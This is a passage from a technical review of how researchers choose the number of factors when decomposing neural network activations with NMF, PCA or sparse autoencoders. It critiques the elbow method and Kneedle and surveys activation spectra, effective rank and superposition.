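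### Work since 2025

In *FACE*, Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025) used 25 factors, citing CRAFT's use of the same number, but CRAFT gives no reason for it. They decomposed activations of two image classifiers, ResNet-34 and MobileNetV2, with one matrix per class. The rows came from 64-pixel crops of at least 1,000 images. FACE adds a penalty to NMF when the network's predictions from the reconstructed activations differ from its original predictions.

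Unlike the earlier users of 25, Bhusal and colleagues tested the number. They varied the number of factors from 5 to 50 and measured how fast the classifier lost accuracy as they removed the most important concepts, and how fast it recovered as they put them back. On ImageNet and on COCO, a set of everyday photographs, both scores improved sharply up to 25 factors and then levelled off. They reported similar trends for celebrity portraits and for MobileNetV2.

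This supports 25 better than a citation would, but they appear to have tuned the strength of the prediction penalty at 25 factors and kept it fixed while varying K, which could favour 25.

They reported a third score, the Gini index, which is high when a few concepts hold most of the importance. It also improved with K, but part of that rise may be automatic, because adding useless concepts can raise the score. The index reaches its maximum of 1 − 1/K when a single concept holds all the importance. That maximum is 0.80 for 5 factors, 0.96 for 25 and 0.98 for 50. FACE scored 0.947 on COCO with ResNet-34 and 25 factors, which no set of 5 factors could reach.

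The study also gives some reason to doubt that one K suits every class. With 25 factors, CRAFT's reconstruction preserved the correct label for all images of English springers but only 40% of images of trains. More factors might have helped with the trains, but FACE preserved every label with the same 25, so the failures could have another cause.

Goodfire's *Painting with concepts using diffusion model latents* describes a tool for editing pictures. Goodfire, an interpretability company, built it on the image-generating model SDXL-Turbo. At the layer they used, the model divides an image into 256 patches, and an SAE represents each patch using a dictionary of 10,240 features. Hundreds of these features can be active in one image, too many to edit one by one, so the tool applies NMF to the 256 × 10,240 matrix of feature weights. The user then paints with the resulting factors. With three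 factors, NMF separated one scene into background trees, a galloping horse and a grassy field.

Goodfire reported that 3 to 8 factors usually gave the most intuitive elements to paint with. The company based this judgement on using the tool and published no measurements to support it. However, the right criterion for painting is whether people find the elements useful, which a fit curve does not measure.

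The developers also removed SAE features that encode only position, such as the top edge of the image, from the matrix before fitting NMF. NMF had often produced whole factors for these features, which appeared as stripes along the border and were not useful for painting. Raising K instead might have added the missing objects, but the user would still have had to ignore the stripes.

*Transformers learn factored representations* uses a variance threshold, but not to decide how many factors a person should interpret. Shafran and colleagues tried several values of K for semi-NMF. The ConSim paper, which presents a test of concept explanations, does the same.

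### Four kinds of reason

Researchers might justify a factor count in four ways: by what a person can read or use, by a convention or software default, by a fit curve, or by a score on a later task such as classification. The table lists the reasons researchers gave in each project in the sample.

| Work | Network | Matrix | K | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lucid | GoogLeNet | one image, 196 × 528 | 6 | software default, unexplained |
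| Ecco | DistilGPT-2 and other language models | one or more texts, tokens × neurons | 10 | software default, unexplained |
| ICE, by Zhang and colleagues | ResNet50, Inception-V3 | one class, image locations × 2,048 | 10 | none |
| CRAFT, by Fel and colleagues | ResNet50V2 | one class, crops × 2,048 | 25 | none |
| COCKATIEL, by Jourdan and colleagues | RoBERTa; LSTM | one class, excerpts × neurons | 10 or 20; 5 | none |
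| Mutahar and Miller | ResNet50 | bird photographs, image locations × 2,048 | 15 | task score |
| FACE, by Bhusal and colleagues | ResNet-34, MobileNetV2 | one class, crops × channels | 25 | convention, then supported by task scores |
| Goodfire | SDXL-Turbo | one image, 256 × 10,240 | 3–8 | what a person can use |

Three of the eight projects in this sample chose K by convention or default, the most common of the four kinds of reason. One relied mainly on a task score and one on what a person can use. None chose K from a curve of the residual or of the explained variance ratio. The other three gave no reason. If the two unexplained software defaults are counted too, five of the eight never justified their number.

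Convention can be a good reason to choose a count. FACE used the same count as CRAFT, so a reader can compare the two methods without wondering whether one had more factors. But 25 was first used for a network with 2,048 channels in its last block, and FACE applied it to ResNet-34, which has 512. Testing other counts also doesn't take very long. Bhusal and colleagues needed about half a minute to decompose a class of 1,500 images at K = 25.

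Many of these projects show only some of the concepts they fit, so K is also less limited by how much a person can read. ICE fitted 10 concepts and showed five. COCKATIEL fitted 20 on film reviews and showed three for each class. CRAFT fitted 25, and most of its illustrations show the top three or four. CRAFT and COCKATIEL both rank concepts by randomly reducing their weights and measuring how much of the resulting change in the prediction each concept accounts for. An analyst who ranks concepts this way can use a larger K, since nobody has to read the unimportant ones. K still affects what the reader sees, because in NMF it can change the top concepts too.

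### How the purpose changes the count

The right number of factors depends on what they have to cover. In the invented layer from the first section, the cat tokens alone need one factor, the cat and dog tokens together need two, and all six tokens need three, although the network is the same each time.

Six groups may describe a single photograph well, since it usually contains a few objects and a background, but they could not describe everything the layer does across the thousand classes of ImageNet. Even 10 concepts per class would make 10,000 in total. Many would probably overlap, since grass and sky appear in photographs of many things, but nothing suggests that only 10 or 25 distinct concepts would remain.

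Mutahar and Miller's results support the same conclusion. The scores of the linear model they used for comparison fell sharply with only five concepts, and more so when there were more species. Telling more species apart is also harder, so having too few concepts may not explain the whole drop.

Goodfire's tool uses both kinds of count, and they are not interchangeable. Its 10,240 SAE features cover what the layer represents across many images, while 3 to 8 factors organise the features present in one image. To choose the dictionary size, the developers trained SAEs with 4 to 16 times as many features as the layer has dimensions. They preferred 8 times, based on both measured results and their own inspection.

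Factors from a single image are easy to interpret, but an analyst can learn little from them about other images. In the invented layer, an analyst who saw only the cat tokens would find neurons 1 and 2 always active together and might call the factor "cat". The analyst would need the dog tokens to see that neuron 1 responds to both animals. The "dog" factor from one photograph may also be a different direction from the "dog" factor in the next, so an analyst must match the factors before using them to follow one pattern across a dataset.

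Decomposing one class at a time falls in between. The concepts apply to many images but describe only what the layer does for that class. FACE's scores level off at 25 factors, which suggests that 25 are enough to explain predictions of "golf ball" or "church". The layer may distinguish many more things in those photographs that don't affect the prediction, and a researcher looking for unexpected content would want those too.

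Even when researchers use one set of factors for many inputs, they have chosen quite different numbers, such as 36 for the chess program AlphaZero and 4, 8 and 16 for a network trained on the video game CoinRun. The number used in one study is therefore a poor guide for another unless their data and purposes are similar.

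## How does the elbow method work, and when does it fail?

Courses and websites widely teach the elbow method, a way to choose the number of factors, K, from a fit curve. None of the eight projects described above chose K from such a curve. In the elbow method, the analyst runs the decomposition for a range of K values, plots the residual against K and picks the point where the curve stops falling steeply and starts to level off. The reasoning is that the factors before this point capture the main patterns, while later ones only subdivide those patterns or fit noise.

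### From Thorndike to Kneedle

The elbow method goes back to *Who Belongs in the Family?* (Thorndike, 1953), a talk about sorting Air Force jobs into families. Supervisors had rated 12 jobs on 19 attributes, such as strength and accuracy, and Thorndike grouped the jobs so that those in the same family were as similar as possible. Adding a family always reduced the average distance within families, so minimizing that distance could not determine how many families to use. Thorndike wanted a significance test but could not devise one, so he suggested that a "sudden marked flattening" in the curve of distance against number of families ought to identify the right number, though he doubted that this method worked.

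He then tried this on three artificial data sets, each with points scattered around four centres, and reported that the curves gave the idea little support. He also suggested letting practical limits set the number of families. For example, an organisation that can manage only six appraisals of each person should make six families.

In 1966 Raymond Cattell, another psychologist, proposed the scree test for PCA. Cattell plotted the spectrum, which is the variance of each component from largest to smallest. The plot often drops steeply after a few large variances, then levels off into many small ones, which resemble scree, the loose rock at the foot of a cliff. The analyst keeps the components above the scree. This plot contains the same information as the residual curve, since each component's variance is the amount by which it lowers the residual, but the bend comes one place later. With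 five large components, the residual curve bends at 5, while the first small value in the spectrum is at 6.

Both methods leave the bend to the analyst's eye. Kneedle, which Satopää and colleagues published in 2011, is one of several attempts to replace the eye with a formula. They designed it for tuning computer systems, where a "knee" is the setting beyond which further changes cost more than they are worth, as *Deep Learning Approach for Knee Point Detection on Noisy Data* (2024) explains. For a fit curve, its central rule has four steps:

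1. Compute the residual for every K from 0 to M, the largest factor count on the plot.
2. Rescale both axes to run from 0 to 1.
3. Draw a straight line between the two ends of the curve, from (0, 1) to (1, 0).
4. Take the K whose point lies farthest below the line.

If x is the rescaled factor count and y the rescaled residual, the curve's distance from the line x + y = 1 is (1 − x − y)/√2, so the elbow is where 1 − x − y is largest. The full algorithm also smooths the curve and uses a threshold to decide which maximum counts as the elbow.

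Each extra factor raises x by 1/M and lowers y by that factor's share of the total improvement. The curve therefore moves away from the line as long as each new factor explains more variance than the average factor on the plot. When the gains shrink from one factor to the next, as they always do in PCA, the elbow is the last factor with an above-average gain.

### A curve with a kink

Suppose five factors explain 18% of the variance each, and another 95 share the remaining 10%, at about 0.1% each. The average gain per factor is 9.1% on a plot that runs to 10 factors, 4.6% on one that runs to 20, and 1% on one that shows all 100. Each average lies between 0.1% and 18%, so the elbow is at 5 every time. The analyst only has to extend the plot past the fifth factor, because the curve is a straight line up to that point.

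### A curve without one

Suppose that component i explains 1/(i(i + 1)) of the variance, so the first explains a half, the second a sixth and the third a twelfth. Since 1/(i(i + 1)) equals 1/i − 1/(i + 1), all but the first and last terms cancel in the sum, and the first K components leave 1/(K + 1) of the variance unexplained.

On a plot from 0 to M, the rescaled coordinates are

$$x=\frac{K}{M},\qquad y=\frac{\frac{1}{K+1}-\frac{1}{M+1}}{1-\frac{1}{M+1}}=\frac{M-K}{M(K+1)},$$

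and the quantity to maximise is

$$1-x-y=\frac{K(M-K)}{M(K+1)}.$$

Setting its derivative with respect to K to zero gives K² + 2K = M, or (K + 1)² = M + 1. The elbow is therefore at

$$K=\sqrt{M+1}-1.$$

In this example, the analyst's choice of M, the largest number of components plotted, determines where the elbow appears. For the same data, the elbow is at 4 components when M is 24, at 9 when M is 99, and at 19 when M is 399. The components up to the elbow explain 80%, 90% and 95% of the variance respectively.

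Many curves fall between these extremes. If the first component explains 50% and each later one explains half as much as the one before, the elbow also moves, but more slowly.

| Largest K on the plot | Five large factors, then 95 small ones | Each gain half the last | Gains of 1/(i(i + 1)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| 99 | 5 | 6 | 9 |
| 399 | only 100 factors exist | 8 | 19 |

Always plotting every component removes the choice of how many to plot, but it makes the elbow depend on the width of the layer, even when the components that matter are identical. For example, if component i has a gain of 1/(i(i + 1)), the elbow is at 27 for a layer with 768 neurons and at 63 for a layer with 4,096.

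The range of the plot determines how much variance a factor must explain to be kept. Extending the plot to 99 in effect sets that threshold at 1%, the average gain on that plot. An analyst who wants a 1% threshold can apply it directly, without looking for an elbow. With Kneedle, the threshold is easy to miss because it depends on the range of the axis, which few people would think to justify.

The elbow method can reject a factor that captures a real pattern if that factor reduces the error too little. In the invented layer from the first section, the three factors reduce the squared residual from 28 to 10, then 2, then 0. Kneedle puts the elbow at 1 if the plot stops at three factors and at 2 if it runs to four, the number of neurons. Both choices leave out the third factor, which distinguishes cats from dogs.

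### Schubert's case against the elbow

Schubert (2022), in *Stop using the elbow criterion for k-means*, argued that researchers should abandon the method and that reviewers should probably reject conclusions based on it. The main evidence is five toy data sets whose elbow plots look much alike. One has three well-separated clusters, one has three overlapping clusters, and one has 25 "blobs". The other two have no clusters. In one, the points are spread evenly over an area, and in the other they are drawn from a single bell-shaped distribution. Schubert ran Kneedle and several other elbow formulas on each data set, with two limits on the number of clusters.

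The smooth curve above helps explain the results. If points are spread evenly over a flat area, k clusters leave roughly 1/k of the variance unexplained. (Schubert derives 1/k for points along a line, but doesn't account for each of the k segments holding only 1/k of the points. The residual along a line falls as 1/k², and 1/k is correct in two dimensions.) A single cluster centre explains none of the variance, so k clusters correspond to K = k − 1 in the formula. Kneedle should therefore find about √m clusters in two-dimensional noise when the plot runs to m clusters. The table compares this prediction with Schubert's results.

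| Data set | True number | Largest k tried | √ of largest k | Kneedle's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-separated | 3 | 10 | 3.2 | 3 |
| | | 25 | 5 | 3 |
| Overlapping | 3 | 10 | 3.2 | 3 |
| | | 25 | 5 | 5 |
| Many blobs | 25 | 50 | 7.1 | 8 |
| | | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| Even noise | 1 | 10 | 3.2 | 4 |
| | | 25 | 5 | 5 |
| Bell-shaped noise | 1 | 10 | 3.2 | 4 |
| | | 25 | 5 | 6 |

The square root doesn't depend on the data, yet it is within one of Kneedle's answer in nine of the ten rows, all but the well-separated set with the longer plot. Kneedle's correct answer of 3 for the overlapping clusters looks like luck, since the same formula gives about 3 for any smooth curve of that length.

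Kneedle also can't indicate that there are no clusters, because any curve that sags below the line joining its ends has a point farthest from that line. Schubert argued that a good rule must be able to return a single cluster and should subtract the fall in the residual that random data would produce anyway.

Schubert also objected that multiplying all the data by a constant, which multiplies the squared residual by the square of that constant, changes the answer of most geometric methods. This objection doesn't apply to Kneedle, because stretching an axis changes every point's distance from the line by the same factor, so the farthest point stays the same. Rescaling only some of the columns, however, changes the shape of the data and can change the whole curve.

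### The reply, and a test of it

Schubert also gives the best defence of the method. When the groups are well separated, the residual drops sharply until each group has its own centre, and the curve bends clearly at the right number. On the well-separated set, every elbow formula Schubert tried gave three clusters at both limits, except one variant that gave no result at the shorter limit.

The curve with five large factors supports this defence, because its elbow reflects structure in the data. The curve with gains of 1/(i(i + 1)) shows the defence's limits, because the position of its elbow depends on how many factors are plotted. An analyst may not be able to tell the two kinds of curve apart from a single plot, since both fall steeply and then flatten, but plotting them over a longer range does distinguish them. With gains of 1/(i(i + 1)), making the plot four times as long roughly doubles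 the number of factors at the elbow, whereas an elbow at a real kink stays where it is.

However, data can have structure even if the elbow moves. Suppose five factors explain 12% each, 20 more explain 1.5% each, and 75 share the last 10%. The elbow is at 5 if the plot ends anywhere from 6 to 63 factors, and at 25 if it runs longer. Five is a reasonable answer for the coarse structure, and 25 for the fine structure. Schubert's blobs may be a similar case. Going from seven clusters to eight separated a distant group and improved the fit markedly, while going from 24 to 25 only separated three overlapping blobs. Schubert considered both 8 and 25 useful answers.

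Computing the elbow for many values of M is therefore more informative than computing it for one or two. An elbow that stays in place over long ranges of M and then jumps suggests real kinks in the curve, while one that drifts steadily suggests a smooth curve. PCA needs only one fit for all values of M, so this takes almost no extra computation. Toy data can't show whether the curves from real networks have such kinks.

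### Elbow indices that ignore the far end

A different remedy is to compare each point only with its neighbours, so that the end of the plot has no influence. Rykov, de Amorim and colleagues (2024), in *Inertia-Based Indices to Determine the Number of Clusters in K-Means*, tested three such indices. If D(K) is the residual with K clusters, the first index is

$$EL_1(K)=\frac{D(K-1)-D(K)}{D(K)-D(K+1)}.$$

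This measure divides the improvement from adding the Kth factor by the improvement from adding the next one, and the analyst chooses the K with the highest ratio. EL₂ and EL₃ do the same with residuals two and three steps away.

On the curve with five large factors, all three indices are highest at K = 5, where they equal 171. On the curve with gains of 1/(i(i + 1)), EL₁ is (K + 2)/K, which is highest at K = 1. EL₂ is (K + 3)/(K − 1), highest at 2, and EL₃ is (K + 4)/(K − 2), highest at 3. Each index returns the smallest K for which it can be computed. The indices no longer depend on the length of the plot, but on a smooth curve they just return the step size. Extending the plot won't reveal this problem, because the answer will stay the same.

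EL₁ is also unreliable when the curve is noisy. Far along the curve the improvements are tiny, so the ratio of one to the next can be large by chance. This probably explains some of Schubert's results for the curvature index, which equals EL₁ minus one. The index gave 38 clusters for the 25 blobs. For the bell-shaped noise, it gave 3 with the shorter plot and 21 with the longer one.

Wider steps average out some of that noise, and they helped in practice. Rykov and colleagues generated data sets of 2,500 rows with 7, 15 or 21 clusters and varied how much the clusters overlapped. They judged EL₂ the best of the three elbow indices, but the silhouette width did best overall on these data. It compares each row's distance to its own cluster with its distance to the nearest other cluster, and doesn't use the residual. On a separate benchmark with eight clusters of very unequal size, EL₂'s average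 error in the number of clusters was 18%, compared with 28% for the silhouette.

These results are the best evidence in favour of an elbow rule. However, all the data sets contained at least two known groups and the search began at K = 2, so the tests can't show whether EL₂ would find clusters in noise. Rykov and colleagues also used 11 real data sets, but left three out of their detailed comparison because no index recovered the known groups reasonably well.

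### Do people see the same elbow?

People choosing an elbow by eye often disagree. Streiner (1998), in *Factors Affecting Reliability of Interpretations of Scree Plots*, gave 6 experienced and 11 novice raters ten scree plots, five from artificial data and five from real data. Streiner measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when all raters agree on every plot and near 0 when their answers vary as much within a plot as between plots. It was 0.33 for both groups on the artificial data. On the real data it was 0.05 for one group and 0.00 for the other, and experience did not help.

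In *Inter-Rater Reliability of Scree Test and Mean Square Ratio Test* (1979), Crawford and Koopman also found very low agreement among five raters who applied the scree test to simulated data, with 100 samples at each of three sample sizes.

Both results may overstate how much raters disagree in practice. The intraclass correlation compares the spread of answers on one plot with the differences between plots. Crawford and Koopman drew all their samples from a single population, so every plot had the same true answer and there were few real differences between plots for raters to agree on. Five raters who answered 3 or 4 roughly at random would have very low reliability, even though none was far off. Streiner's real data sets presumably differed more, but there were only five.

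### Comparing the scree test with a known answer

Low agreement would matter less if most raters were nearly right. In 1977, Cattell and Vogelmann reported that Cattell's scree test located the correct number of factors "within narrow limits" and performed better than Kaiser's rule, which rescales every variable to variance 1 and keeps the components whose variance is above 1.

Kaiser's rule keeps the components with above-average gains, because the average component has a variance of 1 after the rescaling. Kneedle does the same when its residual curve includes every component. Tests of Kaiser's rule are therefore also tests of Kneedle on rescaled data with the full curve.

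*Non-Graphical Solutions for Cattell's Scree Test* (Raîche, Walls and colleagues, 2013) reports one such test. It compares Kaiser's rule with two numerical versions of the scree test on simulated data with three or six main components, using 100 simulations for each component structure. The acceleration factor finds the sharpest turn in the spectrum and keeps the components before it. The optimal coordinate method extends a straight line back from the small variances, which form the scree, and keeps the components on or above that line. The loading is the strength of the link between a component and its main variables.

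| Loading | Variables | Sample size | Acceleration factor correct | Optimal coordinate correct | Kaiser's rule correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 36 | 72 | 17% | 23% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 36 | 180 | 34% | 31% | 7% |
| 0.5 | 72 | 144 | 30% | 20% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 72 | 360 | 47% | 30% | 1% |
| 0.8 | 36 | 72 | 42% | 62% | 53% |
| 0.8 | 36 | 180 | 43% | 70% | 57% |
| 0.8 | 72 | 144 | 49% | 71% | 23% |
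| 0.8 | 72 | 360 | 50% | 82% | 25% |

Of the three methods, the acceleration factor is the most similar to looking for an elbow in a scree plot. It was never right more than half the time. It overestimated the number of factors in at most 3% of simulations, so nearly all its errors were underestimates.

For example, one of their designs has 36 variables and three components, each with a loading of 0.8 on its own 12 variables and 0.2 on the other 24. Without sampling noise, the first three variances are 17.56, 4.60 and 4.60, and the other 33 are 0.28 each. The sharpest bend comes after the first component, so the acceleration factor keeps one component instead of three. The 0.2 loadings create a pattern common to all the variables, which the first component captures. Activations can also have a dominant first component, as happens with massive activations in language models, and an analyst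 looking for the sharpest bend may then find only that component.

Kneedle would choose three components on this noiseless spectrum if the plot showed at least seven. In a finite sample, however, random variation pushes some of the small components above the average, which is the cutoff in Kaiser's rule. With 72 variables and weak loadings, the rule kept about 19 components too many.

Unlike an analyst reading a plot, both of Raîche and colleagues' scree indices count a component only if its variance exceeds what random data of the same size would produce. On a smoothly flattening spectrum, every component lies above the line used for the optimal coordinate, so only the comparison with random data limits the count. The 82% figure therefore partly reflects that comparison, which did slightly better on its own, at 88%.

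People reading the plots seem to make the opposite error from the acceleration factor. Raîche and colleagues, summarising earlier simulations, reported that the visual scree test tends to keep too many components, though seldom more than two extra. That is respectable accuracy when the true number is three or six, and better than the low agreement between raters would suggest. But the simulated data in these studies had a definite number of components.

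### The bumpy curve of NMF

PCA gives a smooth residual curve, but NMF requires a separate optimisation for each K. If some of these stop at poor local minima, the residuals for those values of K are too high, and the curve can even rise as K increases.

If the residual rises when K increases, the optimisation has always failed, because adding a factor with zero weight everywhere turns a solution with K factors into an equally good one with K + 1. Smaller errors are harder to notice, and on a smooth curve they are enough to move the elbow. With gains of 1/(i(i + 1)) and a plot that runs to 99, every K from 7 to 12 scores within 1% of the maximum. If the run at K = 9 ends with a residual 1% too high, the elbow moves to 10. On the curve with five large factors, plotted to 100, the residual at K = 5 would have to be 9% too high before the elbow moved.

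On a bumpy curve, the result can also depend on the algorithm's settings. According to *Parameter Examples*, in the documentation for kneed, a Python package for Kneedle, the default setting returns the first knee it finds, even if a later point lies farther from the line. Another setting keeps searching and replaces earlier answers with later ones. The choice makes little difference on a smooth curve, which has only one maximum, but on a bumpy curve the first knee may be the result of one unlucky run.

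The usual precaution is to run the algorithm many times at each K and keep the lowest residual. An analyst can also start the run at K + 1 from the solution at K plus one new factor, which ensures that the curve never rises. K-means can also get stuck, and Rykov and colleagues found that its elbow indices usually worked better with the average residual over 50 runs than with the lowest. When clusters overlapped heavily, the lowest was slightly better. Averaging might help NMF too, but the average also depends on how often the algorithm gets stuck, which can change with K.

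Solving every K exactly would remove the bumps. *Ultrametric Cluster Hierarchies* (2025) does this for clustering in which distances come from a tree. One calculation gives the best clustering for every K, and the gains provably never grow as K increases. But the curve with gains of 1/(i(i + 1)) also has that property, so an exact solution doesn't stop the elbow from moving when the range of K changes.

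*Decision of the Optimal Rank of a Nonnegative Matrix Factorization Model* (Guven, 2023) applies the elbow method to NMF on the activity of 5,000 genes in 38 leukaemia samples. It locates the elbow with the "unit invariant knee", a relative of Kneedle. With K from 3 to 37, the elbow was at 15 for one NMF algorithm and 14 for another. On a subset of 200 genes, with K from 2 to 6, it was at 3. Guven took this last result as confirmation of the method because earlier work had also settled on three factors.

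Both the genes and the range of K changed between these analyses, so we can't tell which one moved the elbow. The range could explain much of the shift. If the residual is proportional to 1/K, the elbow on a plot from K = a to K = b is at √(ab), which is 3.5 for the short plot and 10.5 for the long one. The elbow on the short plot could also only be at 3, 4 or 5, since an elbow can't be at either end.

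Guven's test on simulated data is more convincing. The data imitated 100 cancer genomes with ten underlying mutation processes, plus noise. The elbow method gave K = 10, although Guven saw no clear bend in the curve. Repeating the analysis with a longer and a shorter range of K would show whether the result depends on the range plotted.

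## Do network activations have an elbow to find?

Most published spectra of language model activations fall smoothly, without the kink that an elbow method needs. Some have sharp drops, but these tend to come after one or two components or after more than a thousand, which is little help to an analyst who wants ten or twenty factors. A clear bend in that range can also result from the choice of inputs.

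### Spectra that follow a power law

Many researchers describe a spectrum with a power law, in which the variance of component i is proportional to i^(−α). A larger α means a steeper fall. With α = 1, the tenth component has a tenth of the first one's variance, and the hundredth has a tenth of the tenth's. The variance falls by the same factor each time i grows tenfold, so no elbow separates the large components from the small ones.

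In *Spectral Scaling Laws in Language Models*, Jha and Reagen (2025) trained small LLaMA models (70 to 250 million parameters) on web text and reported exponents of about 1.1 to 1.3 for the hidden activations in each layer's MLP. With an exponent of 1.2 and 3,072 neurons, the first component holds 22% of the variance and the first tenth of the components hold 87%. Even on a curve this steep, the elbow moves with the number of components plotted. Kneedle would put it at 15 on a plot of 100 components, at 93 on a plot of 1,000, and at 226 on a plot of all 3,072.

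Slower declines also occur. *From Geometry to Generalization* (2026) examines the final layer of OLMoE, an open language model, at 20 million positions in web text. It averages the activations that precede each possible next token and fits a power law to the spectrum of those averages. The exponent was below 1 in all six copies of the model saved late in training, and the estimates differed by less than 0.002. Averaging removes variation among activations that precede the same token, so the spectrum of the raw activations could look different. With an exponent below 1, the elbow moves roughly in proportion to the length of the plot.

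Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) also found power-law spectra when they studied the open model families OLMo-2 and Pythia in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*. They used the last layer's activation at the final token of each text. They then used SciQ, a set of four-option science questions, to test what a cut near the top of the spectrum would discard.

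| Model | Original accuracy | Only the top 10 directions | Only the top 50 | All but the top 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 83.8% | 22.5% | 31.8% | 83.5% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 89.6% | 20.2% | 32.7% | 90.6% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 97.0% | 15.5% | 30.8% | 97.0% |

Guessing would score about 25%, so the 50 directions with the most variance were nearly useless for this task by themselves. The models answered just as well without them. An elbow anywhere in the first 50 components would have separated directions by variance, but not by whether they were needed for this task.

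These spectra all come from language models. Generalising about image networks is risky, since the two versions of DINOv2 described earlier had very different spectra.

### Drops near the top

Some spectra do have an obvious drop, usually because of the outlier dimensions described earlier. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) counts the components needed to explain 50–90% of the variance. At some depths, one or two components were enough for models with very large activations, such as Qwen2.5-1.5B and versions of GPT-2. Models whose activations grew gradually with depth, such as Llama-3-8B, needed hundreds at every depth. An elbow at 1 or 2 is therefore a reason to check for outliers before concluding that the layer is simple.

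A drop in the spectrum can also mean that training has failed. Jha and Reagen trained a 250-million-parameter model with normalisation after each block instead of before it. With wide MLPs, almost all the variance collapsed into one or two directions within a few thousand training steps, which would have given a very clear elbow. But the model had learned almost nothing. Its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was about 1,430, compared with 27 for the same design with a narrow MLP.

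### Effective rank and the participation ratio

Since the spectrum often has no kink, researchers summarise it with a single number that works on any curve. Let λᵢ be the variance of component i and pᵢ its share of the total. The two most common summaries are

$$\text{participation ratio}=\frac{\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}=\frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2},\qquad \text{effective rank}=\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\Big).$$

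The participation ratio and the effective rank both equal m when m components have equal variance and the rest have none, and both equal 1 when one component has all the variance. Otherwise, small components hardly affect the participation ratio, because it squares each component's share of the variance. The effective rank is the exponential of the entropy, a measure of how evenly the variance is spread, and a long tail of small components can raise it a lot.

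Some researchers calculate the effective rank from singular values instead of variances. For centred data, singular values are proportional to the square roots of the variances, so the large and small components are closer in relative size and the effective rank is higher. The table compares all three calculations on simple spectra, including two spectra from the previous section.

| Spectrum | Participation ratio | Effective rank, from variances | Effective rank, from singular values |
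|---|---|---|---|
| Three equal variances, then zeros | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Each variance half the last | 3 | 4 | 7.9 |
| Five components with 18% each, then 95 sharing 10% | 6.2 | 9.3 | 56 |

The first two spectra have the same participation ratio, although one ends abruptly after three components and the other has no kink. The third has an obvious kink at 5, but none of the three summary values is 5. These summaries measure how widely the variance is spread and don't identify a cutoff. If an analyst sets K to the effective rank, K will depend heavily on the formula used.

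The choice of formula matters just as much in real layers. In Jha and Reagen's 130-million-parameter model, whose MLPs are 6,144 neurons wide, the typical layer had a participation ratio of 53 and an effective rank of 1,257. Their "effective dimension", which combines the two, was 101.

Those figures also show that a single exponent describes these layers only loosely. An exact power law with an exponent between 1.1 and 1.3 over 6,144 components would have a participation ratio of at most 28 and an effective rank of at most 265. The measured variance is spread far more widely, so at least part of the spectrum must be flatter than the reported exponents suggest. The spectrum may bend gently somewhere, but neither the participation ratio nor the effective rank can show where.

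### Attention outputs

The best evidence for a real drop far down the spectrum comes from attention, the part of a layer that moves information between tokens. In *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) recorded 10 million activations at each of several points in Llama-3.1-8B, whose layers are 4,096 numbers wide. After excluding extreme outliers, they computed the effective rank from singular values and found that it was about 60% of the width for attention outputs, compared with about 90% for MLP outputs and the residual stream.

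Wang and colleagues traced much of the difference to the output projection, the matrix that combines the results of a layer's attention heads and strongly shrinks some directions. The spectrum follows that of the heads' combined results among the largest components, and the projection lowers it mainly in the tail.

They also measured the drop in two other ways at the middle layer, and each gives a different cut:

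| Criterion | Directions in attention outputs | Share of the width |
|---|---|---|
| Enough to recover 99% of the prediction loss caused by deleting the output | about 1,600 | 39.1% |
| Effective rank | about 2,520 | about 62% |
| Singular value above 1% of the largest | about 3,060 | 74.7% |

This is useful for compressing activations or designing an SAE, but not for choosing between 10 factors and 30. A high effective rank also doesn't mean that variance is spread evenly. If the variance of the i-th direction fell as 1/i across 3,072 directions, the effective rank computed from singular values would be 77% of the width, yet the top tenth of the directions would hold 73% of the variance.

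Attention outputs have low rank, but adding them can still raise the effective rank of the residual stream. *How Language Models Compress and Compare* (2026) tracks the residual stream through one layer, which it calls the bottleneck, in Pythia-2.8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Adding the attention output raised the effective rank by about 5% on average, and adding the MLP output lowered it by about 7%. An output confined to relatively few directions can spread the stream's variance more evenly if the stream had little variance in those directions before.

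### More features than dimensions

Even if the spectrum drops sharply, the position of the drop might not match the number of features the layer represents. A feature is a property of the input, such as "this text is in French". According to the superposition hypothesis, a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are not perpendicular. Because these directions overlap, features interfere with each other when several are active together, but the network can tolerate this if only a few are active at a time.

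A layer with two neurons can represent three features by giving them directions 120 degrees apart. If only one feature is active at a time, the direction of the activation identifies it. However, the activation matrix has rank 2, and if the three features are equally common and equally strong, PCA finds two components with equal variance and no sign of a third feature.

The same happens on a larger scale. If 1,000 equally important features have random directions in a layer 100 neurons wide, and each switches on independently, random matrix theory predicts that the component variances will decline smoothly from about 1.7 times the average to about 0.5 times. All 100 components are needed, and the spectrum has no bend that would indicate 1,000 features.

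The rank of an activation matrix can't exceed the width of the layer, so PCA and NMF can reconstruct the matrix exactly once K reaches that width. If the layer has more features than neurons, the true number of features is in the range where every K fits equally well.

SAEs can have more entries than the layer has dimensions because they limit how many are active at once. Wang and colleagues found that low effective rank was associated with dead entries, which never activate, in SAEs trained on attention outputs. But the rank did not limit how many entries could be used. On activations with an effective rank of about 2,500, an SAE with 32,768 entries and 50 active per token had about 16,000 dead entries after ordinary training, but only about four when they initialised its directions within the 768 strongest directions of the activations.

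This doesn't establish that the layer contains 32,768 features, since an SAE can use an entry that doesn't match anything the network uses as a unit. Wang and colleagues also point out that the success of such methods doesn't directly test superposition, a hypothesis researchers still debate. If the hypothesis is wrong for some layer, that layer's rank could be a meaningful count. The spectrum alone can't show whether the hypothesis holds for a given layer.

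### How SAE error falls with dictionary size

If we can't count features from the spectrum, we could look for an elbow in the error of SAEs as their dictionaries grow. In *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) measured how this error changes with dictionary size, using SAEs trained at OpenAI on GPT-4's residual stream, five sixths of the way through the network. They kept exactly k dictionary entries active per token, rescaled every activation to length 1, and measured the error as the fraction of variance unexplained.

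For a dictionary with n entries, they fitted the law

$$L(n,k)=e^{-0.50+0.26\ln k-0.017\ln n-0.042\ln k\ln n}+e^{-1.32-0.085\ln k}.$$

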